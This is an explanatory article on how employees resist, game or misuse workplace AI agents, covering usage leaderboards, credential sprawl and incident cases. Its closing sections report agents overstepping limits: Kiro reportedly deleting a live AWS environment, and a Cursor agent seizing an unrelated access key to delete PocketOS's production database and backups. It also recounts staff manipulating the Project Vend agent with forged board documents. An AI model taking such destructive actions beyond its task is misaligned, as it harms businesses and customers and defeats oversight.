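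Some users liked the agent. One called it a "lifesaver", and in another team it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. Others resented it for tagging a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, sharing a link to someone's unfinished poster, and leaving so many mistaken comments on documents that developers lost much of a morning. It also sent people private messages about their tone, including one about a joke it had taken seriously.

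Most people who avoided the agent did so because of something it had done, and none did so to make it fail. One user learned not to trust the agent and began ignoring it. Some moved to chats without it, either to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to keep some independence. One felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. A few worried about what would be left for people to do.

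How the agent was introduced also mattered. Every team member had signed a consent form, yet one said the agent had been "thrust upon us" and judged everything it did with that in mind. People who felt the experiment was their own were more forgiving of similar faults. It is uncertain whether this sense of ownership made them more forgiving, because people who enjoy trying new software are more likely both to choose an agent and to put up with it.

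The study can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers sought out people with positive and negative views, and the company's staff are used to experimental AI. The agent's developers also co-wrote the paper, although they did not choose the participants or see the raw interviews.

Project Vend provides direct evidence of staff defeating an agent. In this Anthropic trial, Claude ran an office shop and gave discounts to employees who asked. Claude also offered a general staff discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, then resumed them within days.

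Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further, Joanna Stern wrote in the paper in December 2025. One persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it began giving its stock away. After the operators added a second agent as chief executive, staff forged board documents suspending the second agent's authority, and everything became free again.

The newsroom was testing the system with Anthropic's agreement, so finding its weaknesses was useful work, and people at Anthropic mostly wanted cheap snacks and some fun. Fear of replacement had little to do with either case. Doing the same to a real purchasing agent would be misuse. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but an employee with an expense claim also has more to gain than a free snack.

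### Algorithm aversion

Seeing a system make mistakes may also lead people to abandon it, even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do, then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. The model was more accurate on average, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This held even for people who had seen it outperform the human.

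A clerk could easily abandon an invoice agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose the agent gets two matches in 100 wrong and the clerk gets three wrong. The clerk sees the agent's errors on a screen, labelled as the agent's, but may never learn of their own. Dropping the agent would therefore feel prudent, even though it would raise the error rate by half.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Being allowed to make small adjustments helped almost as much as being allowed to make larger ones. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also forecast better overall, because more of them relied on the model. This suggests that the manufacturer could let clerks set, within limits, the price difference at which the agent must ask them, which would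 be easy to try.

Later experiments found that people do not always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested identical advice on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, and people relied on it more when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experts relied on it less than others did, which made them less accurate. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective.

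Aversion therefore seems to depend on whether people have seen the system fail, how expert they think they are, and what kind of task it is, rather than on a general dislike of machines. But these experiments tested advice and forecasts, and nobody's job was at stake. When an agent acts on its own, colleagues have to fix its errors, as the developers with the mistaken comments did. After this has happened a few times, ignoring the agent may be a reasonable response to the extra work, even if it is right most of the time.

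### When resistance is a correct judgement

Charles Radclyffe, who founded a business software company, argues in ITPro that if teams resist a tool, either the tool is unfit or the incentives are broken. Infobae's *Los empleados ya decidieron qué IA utilizan en sus empresas* (2026) goes further and calls sabotage a rational defence against bad management. It cites Writer's survey, in which 75% of executives called their AI strategy "more for show" than real guidance and only 23% saw a significant return from agents. Employees' confidence in their company's strategy fell from 47% to 31% in a year, although a change in the countries surveyed may account for part of the fall.

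This argument is a good defence of refusal, because if most executives think the plan is for show, an employee who ignores it is probably not depriving the firm of much. It is a weaker defence of other behaviour on the list, since pasting confidential data into a public chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a bad plan. Poor returns across a company also don't show that an agent is useless for a particular task. Even if the strategy is bad, a clerk may be wrong about whether the agent can handle the invoices.

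A firm could find out which explanation fits its own staff. The simplest test is to give the agent and the clerks the same few hundred invoices, including awkward ones that the clerks choose, and compare their errors and hours. If the agent does worse, the clerks had good reason to doubt it.

When and where employees avoid an agent can also indicate why they avoid it. Employees who are judging quality should avoid it only on tasks it does badly. Those who fear replacement have most reason to avoid it where it works best, just as Roy's operators held back on the jobs where they could have been fastest. With algorithm aversion, use would drop soon after a visible mistake and stay low even on tasks where the agent still outperforms the clerk.

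The manufacturer could test more convincingly whether fear reduces use by offering a job guarantee to half its teams, chosen at random, and leaving the agent unchanged. If use rose in those teams, fear had been holding it down. The manufacturer could then improve the agent for a different random half and see whether that helped more. The Writer and Gartner surveys cannot substitute for this experiment because they rely on the reasons people give, and it is safer to say "the tool has security problems" than "I am afraid for my job".

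### Threats and promises

Many executives use threats to get employees to adopt AI. In Writer's survey, 60% planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said those who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. Gartner's *5 Essential Organizational Steps to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) also advises "managing out" employees who opt out, along with redesigning roles. But only 27% of employees thought that refusal could get them fired, according to EMARKETER.

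A threat does make open refusal more expensive. Suppose the manufacturer lets it be known that clerks who don't use the agent will be first to go, which adds ten percentage points to their risk of losing the job. The clerk in the earlier example now has these options:

| What the clerk does | More pleasant work | Added job risk | Wasted time | Net per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | $0 | −$4,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |
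| Uses the agent properly | +$2,500 | −$4,000 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Runs the agent, rejects its matches and works by hand | $0 | $0 | −$250 | −$250 |
| Uses the agent properly, with a job guarantee the clerk believes | +$2,500 | −$800 | $0 | +$1,700 |

The third row assumes that pretending takes half an hour a week, and the last row assumes that the guarantee cuts the added risk to two points. Without the guarantee, the clerk's best choice is to pretend. Usage then looks healthy, as it does with tokenmaxxing, but the firm gains nothing. The rejected matches also make the agent look less accurate than it is, so the threat has led a clerk who would have refused openly to do something closer to real sabotage.

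Threats can work better when managers can check the results and already know that the agent does the job well. Even then, a clerk who notices that the agent misreads partial deliveries may keep quiet, because a complaint could look like resistance. Narayandas adds that when chief executives announce AI plans and job cuts together, people freeze and hope that somebody else will be laid off.

Gartner also advises organisations to explain what will happen to people's jobs, and it found that standard software training does not improve how people feel about AI. People Matters reports that employees who understand their future roles and feel confident of their value use AI up to 24% more. This is only a correlation, and people with secure jobs may use AI more whatever their managers tell them. Still, the advice is consistent with the clerk's calculation, in which perceived risk is the deciding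 factor.

Better communication can't always reassure staff about AI, because their fears may be justified. In Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026), Jamie MacLennan of Telus Health, which sells health services to employers, blames sabotage on the way companies talk about AI. He says younger staff hear that AI will take their jobs, so it is no surprise that they behave destructively. But 69% of the executives in Writer's survey said their companies were making or planning layoffs because of AI, and in those companies a clearer explanation would confirm what staff already fear.

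A firm that does intend to keep its clerks can offer them money as well as an explanation. In the example, the agent is worth $8,750 a year per clerk, so the manufacturer could pay a $2,000 bonus to each clerk who uses it properly, and both sides would gain even without a guarantee. A guarantee might cost less, but the clerks have to believe it. Roy's operators did not trust management to leave the prices alone, and a written agreement with a union would probably reassure a clerk more than a speech from the finance director.

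## Usage targets and agents run only to meet them

If a clerk runs the invoice agent, rejects its matches and does the work by hand, the clerk looks like a keen user to a manager who sees only a usage figure. By spring 2026, staff at large technology companies were using the word "tokenmaxxing" for running AI tools mainly to raise one's recorded token use. This wastes money, but it is understandable that managers counted tokens, since they couldn't easily count anything better.

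### Why managers count tokens

Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, tells Amazon's engineers that long-term outcomes are the best measure. But outcomes take time to appear, and it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. If the manufacturer closes its monthly accounts two days sooner after adopting the invoice agent, the agent may be the reason, or there may have been fewer invoices that month.

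Token use is much easier to measure. AI companies bill by the token, so a record of each user's consumption already exists. The figure is in the same unit for everyone, and an executive can put it in a report to the board. Amazon's senior leadership had ambitious goals. Most teams were to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams aimed for a tenfold gain in output, according to People Matters. Amazon's metrics included some tied to output, but also usage rates and monthly active users.

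### From dashboard to padded use

A usage dashboard leads people to waste tokens only when they can see each other's figures or expect a manager to act on them. For *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely asked engineers at several companies how this happened.

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026. One fairly new engineer there worried about looking like someone who "uses too little AI", though they had no interest in topping the leaderboard. So the engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking them up. The engineer also had it prototype features that nobody planned to build, and gave the agent tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand.

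Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. A widget on their computers showed their spending against these minimums, and a separate tool showed what any colleague had spent. Some engineers asked the coding tools for software unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up their teammates' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which pushes the average up. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year without any change in the work.

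These accounts show how people pad their use, but they come from too few engineers to show how common padding is. Rankings by AI use were common. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) mentions one at Disney that covered about 4,800 technology staff. At Writer, the company behind the sabotage surveys, the top-ranked staff get applause on the company chat and sometimes a gift card. One Writer employee used nearly 11 billion tokens in March, worth more than $50,000. The chief executive, May Habib, admitted that people can game the metric and that some of the use is worthless, but she was content with that.

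### What a reward for tokens does to effort

The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, which *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) gives in its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary statistics in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording in 1997.

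Goodhart's law predicts that token counts will stop tracking useful work, but not how large a reward it takes to cause this or what happens to the useful work in the meantime. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) helps answer both questions. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

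In a simple version, a clerk makes *a* useful runs of the invoice agent and *g* padded ones, and the dashboard shows only the total, a + g. Each counted run brings the clerk a benefit b, perhaps in praise or job security. Each useful run brings a further benefit m, from pride or from a manager who notices the result. If a useful run takes the clerk t minutes and a padded run takes s minutes, padding is the better use of the clerk's time when

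b/s > (b + m)/t, or equivalently b > ms/(t − s)

In this example, a useful run takes six minutes, because the clerk has to choose a suitable invoice and check the match, while a padded run takes 36 seconds. If m is 90 cents, the clerk gains by padding once b exceeds 10 cents. The table shows the results for one hour if each useful run is worth $4 to the firm and every run costs 10 cents in tokens.

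| Reward per counted run | Useful runs | Padded runs | Total on the dashboard | Net value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | +$39 |
| 5 cents | 10 | 0 | 10 | +$39 |
| 20 cents | 0 | 100 | 100 | −$10 |

In the last row the dashboard shows ten times as much use as before, and the firm gets nothing from it.

Padding usage takes much less effort with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot user had to type each pointless question, but one instruction can keep an agent busy all night. If a padded run takes 3.6 seconds of the clerk's attention, the threshold falls from 10 cents to less than one. As s approaches zero, almost any reward for tokens is enough to encourage padding.

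Real clerks would not switch completely, and how much working time they lose depends on whether they can stop. If 50 runs a day satisfy the manager, padding takes half an hour at 36 seconds each, or three minutes with the faster method, which leaves the rest of the day for real invoices. A fixed target therefore mostly wastes tokens, while a ranking can also use up working time because a colleague can always do more runs.

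Holmström and Milgrom argue that when an employer can't measure an important task, it may do best to weaken the reward for the task it can measure, or to pay a flat salary. For the manufacturer, that means not rewarding token use until it can tell useful runs from padded ones.

### Amazon

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. The 80% target alone would have done little damage, since a developer could meet it by asking one question a week, but the leaderboards gave developers a reason to keep using tokens after they had met it.

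Many of them did so on MeshClaw, an internal platform for building agents that can deploy code, sort email and act in the workplace chat service Slack. Maruccia reports in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* that three employees told the *Financial Times* about colleagues who gave MeshClaw needless tasks to raise their token counts. Thousands of employees used the platform every day, so three accounts can't show how widespread this was.

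Amazon said that token use would not affect performance reviews, and told managers to leave it out of them. Staff doubted this, and one told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it". All staff could see the figures at first, but Amazon later limited employees to their own numbers while managers kept full access, according to vc.ru's account of the *FT* report. This made the contest less public, but the people who decide on promotions still had the data. In the model's terms, Amazon was promising that b was zero. Employees had no way to check this promise and, months after a round of 30,000 job cuts, little reason to trust it.

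Later in May Amazon closed KiroRank, which ranked employees by their activity on its coding platform, Kiro. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." He said the ranking had begun with good intentions but had created extra costs (The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). Amazon itself had set the 80% target. A spokesperson, however, called KiroRank an informal tool that employees had built, and said the company still tracks tokens to manage costs (Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*).

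Amazon now prefers to measure what its engineers release. Marc Brooker, a vice-president at its cloud division, calls the measure "feature velocity", meaning product launches and successful changes to live systems (Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*). Engineers could inflate this too by splitting one change into four, but each piece has to work, so this takes far more work than leaving an agent running overnight.

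Terkowitz's memo went to Amazon's engineers in September, and the company published it on 27 October, prompting press reports into November. Terkowitz calls token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs, but also reports that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from 'tokenmaxxing' as AI usage drives up costs* quotes a later passage in which Terkowitz endorses using these metrics "with care and judgement" when engineers think about their careers.

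The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because teams that use AI heavily may have work that suits it or may be better teams anyway. Even if AI did cause their gains, Goodhart's law implies that the correlation could break down once careers depend on usage figures.

The memo also lets engineers report that AI doesn't help with their work, calling this "a finding, not a failing". But managers are to watch the tenth percentile of adoption for teams that aren't embracing the tools. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, asks whether an engineer who reports such a finding will end up in the group being watched. The worry is fair, especially since some team will always be in the bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI.

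### Meta and the price of 281 billion tokens

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that an employee built at Meta and called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

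Munis prices that user's tokens at $5 per million, the cheapest rate for the model Claude Opus 4.6:

281,000 million-token units × $5 = $1,405,000

So one person might have cost Meta about $1.4 million in a month. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies one price to every token. Business Standard explains that AI companies charge separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. Output usually costs several times more. But an agent rereads the same instructions and files at each step, and providers often give a large discount on cached input, which they have recently processed and stored. The next table assumes prices per million tokens of $5 for new input, $25 for output and 50 cents for cached input.

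| Assumed mix of tokens | Average price per million | Top user's month |
|---|---|---|
| All new input | $5.00 | $1.4 million |
| 90% new input, 10% output | $7.00 | $2.0 million |
| 90% cached input, 9% new input, 1% output | $1.15 | $0.3 million |

The last mix is probably the most realistic for an agent that runs for hours. The calculation also leaves out bulk discounts and any use of cheaper models. Estimates for the whole company vary even more. At Munis's price, Meta's cost for the month would be $300 million, while Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps something over $100 million after discounts.

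None of these totals distinguishes padding from useful work. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which colleagues could confirm by reading their prompts. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Both accounts could be true of different people, and the leaderboard would have ranked those people the same way.

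One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use as training data for its next coding model. This is a guess, and throwaway tasks would make poor training data.

The leaderboard came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. Meta said the employee decided alone to remove it, but Gergely attributes the decision to the company. Staff still had other reasons to look like heavy users. Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and had revised its reviews to offer top performers bonuses of 200% or more. It also kept a separate official token dashboard for software engineers.

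### Spending caps

By June 2026 several companies had begun limiting the AI use they had recently encouraged. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) names AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart. Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year by April. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said of the connection between token use and useful features, "That link is not there yet" (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*).

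Infobae reports that Microsoft gave each division a token budget in July, let employees see their own spending and made a cheaper model the default. In an August memo, an executive assured engineers that tokenmaxxing was "not what we are optimizing for" (Moore, 2026). Meta was also considering budgets for its engineers, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thought an engineer's AI tools might eventually cost about as much as employing the engineer. Amazon has not capped its employees' token use.

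Padding accounts for only part of these bills. Agents call a model repeatedly, so costs can rise steeply even when everyone is trying to do useful work. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding job for Claude that failed after exceeding its budget by 860%. Nobody noticed the overrun for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. These figures imply a budget of about $190,000, and a hard limit at that amount would have saved about nine-tenths of the money.

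A cap on each employee is cruder, and in one respect it repeats the earlier mistake, because it still treats all tokens alike. If one engineer turns $2,000 of tokens a month into work worth $10,000, and another wastes $2,000 on padding, the firm is $6,000 ahead. If it caps both at $500, and the first engineer's results shrink in proportion, it gets $2,500 of work for $1,000 and is only $1,500 ahead. The cap stops most of the padding but loses far more in useful work. If their manager instead has $2,000 to divide and gives it all to the first engineer, the firm is $8,000 ahead.

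This example slightly overstates the harm of caps, since people usually do their most valuable tasks first and would lose less than three-quarters of the benefit. Caps also don't reward waste the way a leaderboard does, unless staff expect next year's cap to be cut by whatever they leave unspent this year. A team budget like Microsoft's seems better, but only if the manager knows which engineer is which and answers for the team's results as well as its spending.

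Shopify, the e-commerce company, looked more closely at the work behind the numbers. It built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard so that people would not compete over it. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asks the heaviest users what they are building. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. Thawar told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. These claims come from the executive responsible for the policy, but both practices take little effort, and people inflating their usage would find it awkward to explain what they were building.

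### What people learn by using agents

The best argument for usage targets is that people learn what agents can do by using them, but won't start without a push. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, goes further and argues that "we all should be tokenmaxxing" (The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*).

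Usage targets can make economic sense. Suppose a clerk needs 20 hours of practice before the invoice agent saves any time, and afterwards it saves two hours a week. The firm then recovers the practice time in ten weeks, but the clerk has a slow, frustrating month and may see little of the gain. A temporary target could keep clerks using the agent through that month.

Running an agent only to meet a usage target may still teach the user something. The Microsoft engineer who gave the agent unsuitable work was finding out where it fails, whether or not that was the aim. Asking it to read out the documentation probably taught the engineer much less.

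There is little good evidence on how much people learn this way. Gergely thinks Shopify's leaderboard encouraged developers to try AI tools early on, when the tools were weaker, but offers no figures. Terkowitz's correlation could reflect learning, but it could also reflect strong teams choosing to use more AI. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026) reports that in a pilot with 50 Amazon teams, larger gains in deployment were associated with deliberate changes to the way a team worked. If that is right, a team that adds an agent to its old routine and runs it more often may not gain much. Other supporters have a financial interest in high usage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens a year.

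A company could test the learning argument by giving a random half of its teams a weekly-use target for two months, then dropping it. If those teams got more done than the others six months later, the target was worthwhile. That result would support a temporary target for trying agents, but not ranking people by how much they use them, because an engineer who already uses agents every day would learn little from running the same pointless task a thousand times.

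### What padding does to control

Unlike a padded chatbot question, which only wastes a few cents, a padded task for an agent can change something, because the agent has the same permissions whether or not anybody wants the result. Many MeshClaw calls only read or summarise, so Clubic's *Amazon fixe des objectifs d'usage de l'IA* exaggerates when it argues that each needless call triggers a real action in a live system. But MeshClaw agents can deploy code, and Amazon had already acknowledged several incidents involving Kiro. One employee told the *Financial Times* that MeshClaw's default security configuration "terrifies me".

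People usually discover an agent's mistake when they need the result and find it wrong. Nobody needs the result of a run made only to meet a usage target, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed. If a team has its invoice agent match last month's invoices again, and the agent can schedule payments, it might pay some suppliers twice. The clerk who started the run only wanted it to count towards the target, so a supplier may be the first to notice the extra payment.

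Reading everything afterwards is not realistic either. Meta's top user averaged about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night, for 30 days. If only 1% of that was new text from the model, that would still be about 800 words a second.

Padding also distorts the figures a firm uses to decide how far to trust an agent. Suppose the invoice agent gets 5% of 1,000 real invoices wrong, and clerks add 9,000 trivial runs on which it errs 0.1% of the time. The log then shows 59 errors in 10,000 runs, or about 0.6%. In the earlier example with a monthly $60,000 fraud, the manufacturer could tolerate an error rate of about 1%. The agent's error rate on real invoices is five times that, but a manager reading the log could conclude that it is safe to trust the agent with more.

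A Meta developer blamed some outages on careless AI-written code from people who seemed to care more about volume than quality. That is a related problem, but the accounts from Amazon and Meta don't describe an accident that began with a task run only to raise usage.

A firm that wants its staff to practise can avoid most of this risk by giving them a copy of the payment system that isn't connected to a bank. Clerks could then experiment, or run the agent just to meet a usage target, without paying anyone twice. The firm should also leave runs on the copy out of the agent's error statistics.

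## Agents with too much access and agents nobody registered

A practice copy of the payment system protects the manufacturer only if the invoice agent can't also log in to the real one. An agent's credentials determine what it can reach, and companies often give it a person's credentials.

### Borrowed credentials

The quickest way to connect an agent to a system is to let it use a login that already works. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop may give it access to everything the developer's own account can reach, including passwords and keys saved in files. An administrator may give an office agent a colleague's login, or a service account that several programs share. The agent then inherits permissions that somebody chose for a different user and purpose.

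The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Agents relied on shared service accounts in 43% of their organisations and could operate under a human user's identity in 31% (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). Among respondents, 74% said agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The press release also claims that "most AI agents borrow identities", but the figures can't show this because they count organisations, not agents.

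Borrowed credentials are dangerous partly because companies rely on human habits to make broad access safe. The finance director's login at the manufacturer, for example, can change any supplier's bank details. The director makes perhaps two changes a month, phones the supplier first, and has an assistant who would ask about an odd one. Each change takes five minutes to type, so a director who misread an instruction would get six accounts wrong in half an hour. An agent that needed two seconds for each change would get 900 wrong in the same time.

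People also tend to know why they are running a command. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for the cloud hosting company Railway after an agent deleted a customer's data. The article argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, but an agent may keep going and make things worse.

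Using agents can also weaken the rule that a second person must approve changes to a live system. Under that rule, one employee writes a change and another reviews it. If an agent writes the change, the engineer who started the agent may be the only person who reads it. A company that treats the agent as part of the engineer may not notice that no second person has reviewed the change. Its records may not show this afterwards either, since 68% of the organisations in the Aembit survey could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

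### Least privilege and who pays for it

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. To apply it, someone has to decide which actions the agent may take, on which records, in which copy of the system, and for how long. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders, and to schedule payments to suppliers already on file. It doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or raise its own payment limit.

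An ordinary script takes the same steps every time, so an engineer can list the permissions it will use. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and it will keep getting stuck if the team gives it too little access. It is easier to list what the agent should never do, and when it handles invoices, that list is short. But putting the list in the agent's instructions isn't enough, because instructions only influence what the agent tries to do. The payment system will still accept anything the agent's permissions allow.

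The delay and the danger also affect different people. Suppose a narrow account for the invoice agent takes a week to set up, while the agent could use the finance director's login today. With phone calls before large payments, the agent saves the manufacturer $19,200 a month, so a week's delay costs about $4,400, mostly in clerks' time. Setting up the narrow account also takes an engineer 20 hours, which at $75 an hour costs the accounts department $1,500.

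If the agent has the director's login, however, a forged email could lead it to change a large supplier's bank details and phone number, so that the clerks' calls go to the criminal. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening within a year and would cost $600,000 before the real supplier complained. The average loss is $12,000 a year. The accounts department might bear a tenth of that, through blame and a smaller budget, and the rest would come out of the whole firm's profit.

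| Choice | Delay and set-up | Average fraud loss in the year | Cost to the firm | Cost to the accounts department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week for the narrow account | $5,900 | $0 | $5,900 | $5,900 |
| Use the director's login all year | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Use the director's login for a week, then switch | $1,500 | $230 | $1,730 | $1,520 |

Using the director's login all year is the worst choice for the firm and the best for the department. If the only alternative were to wait for the narrow account, the firm should wait whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%, but the department would wait only if it were above about 10%.

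The option in the last row costs the firm the least, and it stays cheaper than waiting even if the first week is ten times as risky as an average one. But once the agent is running, the department has little reason to spend $1,500 to remove a risk that costs it $1,200. A temporary login therefore needs an expiry date that the department can't extend by itself.

Security teams have the opposite incentive, because they take the blame for a fraud but don't bear the losses from the delay. On these numbers, if the narrow account took more than about two and a half weeks to get, the firm would be better off using the director's login for the whole year. So a company that wants least privilege should forbid broad accounts and also make narrow ones quick to get.

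### The Amazon Web Services outage

In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The *Financial Times* reported the incident in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

Four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper its account, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out. It runs as follows:

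1. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions.
2. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use.
3. Kiro settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service runs.
4. Nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS would normally require a second person.
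5. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

The newspaper reported a second, similar incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event was extremely limited, affecting a single service in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage or databases and no customer enquiries. It also says the misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a login) could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing by hand. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

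Both sides accept that Kiro was in use, one service failed in one region, and somebody's access was too broad. Both also report that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, and The Decoder reports that AWS introduced staff training too. AWS said in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, that the affected region was in mainland China and that the event was brief.

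Only the newspaper's sources gave the 13-hour figure and described the decision to delete the environment. In its rebuttal, Amazon addresses neither and doesn't say whether a second approval was missing. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not touch a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if the incident affected only something internal.

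The agent may have made a difference, even though Amazon is right that a person with the same access role could have deleted the same environment. An engineer fixing a fault would rarely delete a live service's whole environment, and would probably tell someone first. The broad role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose it. A narrower role or review by a second person could have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it.

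Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask, and neither account makes clear which. People often loosen such settings, so the default is weak evidence of what happened here.

The Decoder thinks the new safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's claim of user error. That seems unfair, because a company might well introduce peer review after an ordinary human mistake. But the safeguards do suggest that Amazon saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as in one engineer's settings. Both sides have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) notes. It was also pressing its engineers to use AI every week, which some of the anonymous employees may have resented.

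A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

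Restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped in that case, because the engineer made the change. But according to Fortune (2026), Amazon has said publicly that its systems allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have", which is similar to its explanation for December. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later closed the KiroRank leaderboard, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that this meant new approval rules for engineers who work with AI.

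### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* appears to be wrong in dating the deletion to Saturday 25 April, because Crane's post from that day says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and he also calls 23 April the day before the incident.

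By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it had a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It then took these steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not fit what the system expected.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.
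3. It looked for an access key and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's account. (Railway calls such keys tokens, though they have nothing to do with the tokens that AI companies bill for.)
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

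The volume held the live database. PocketOS's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

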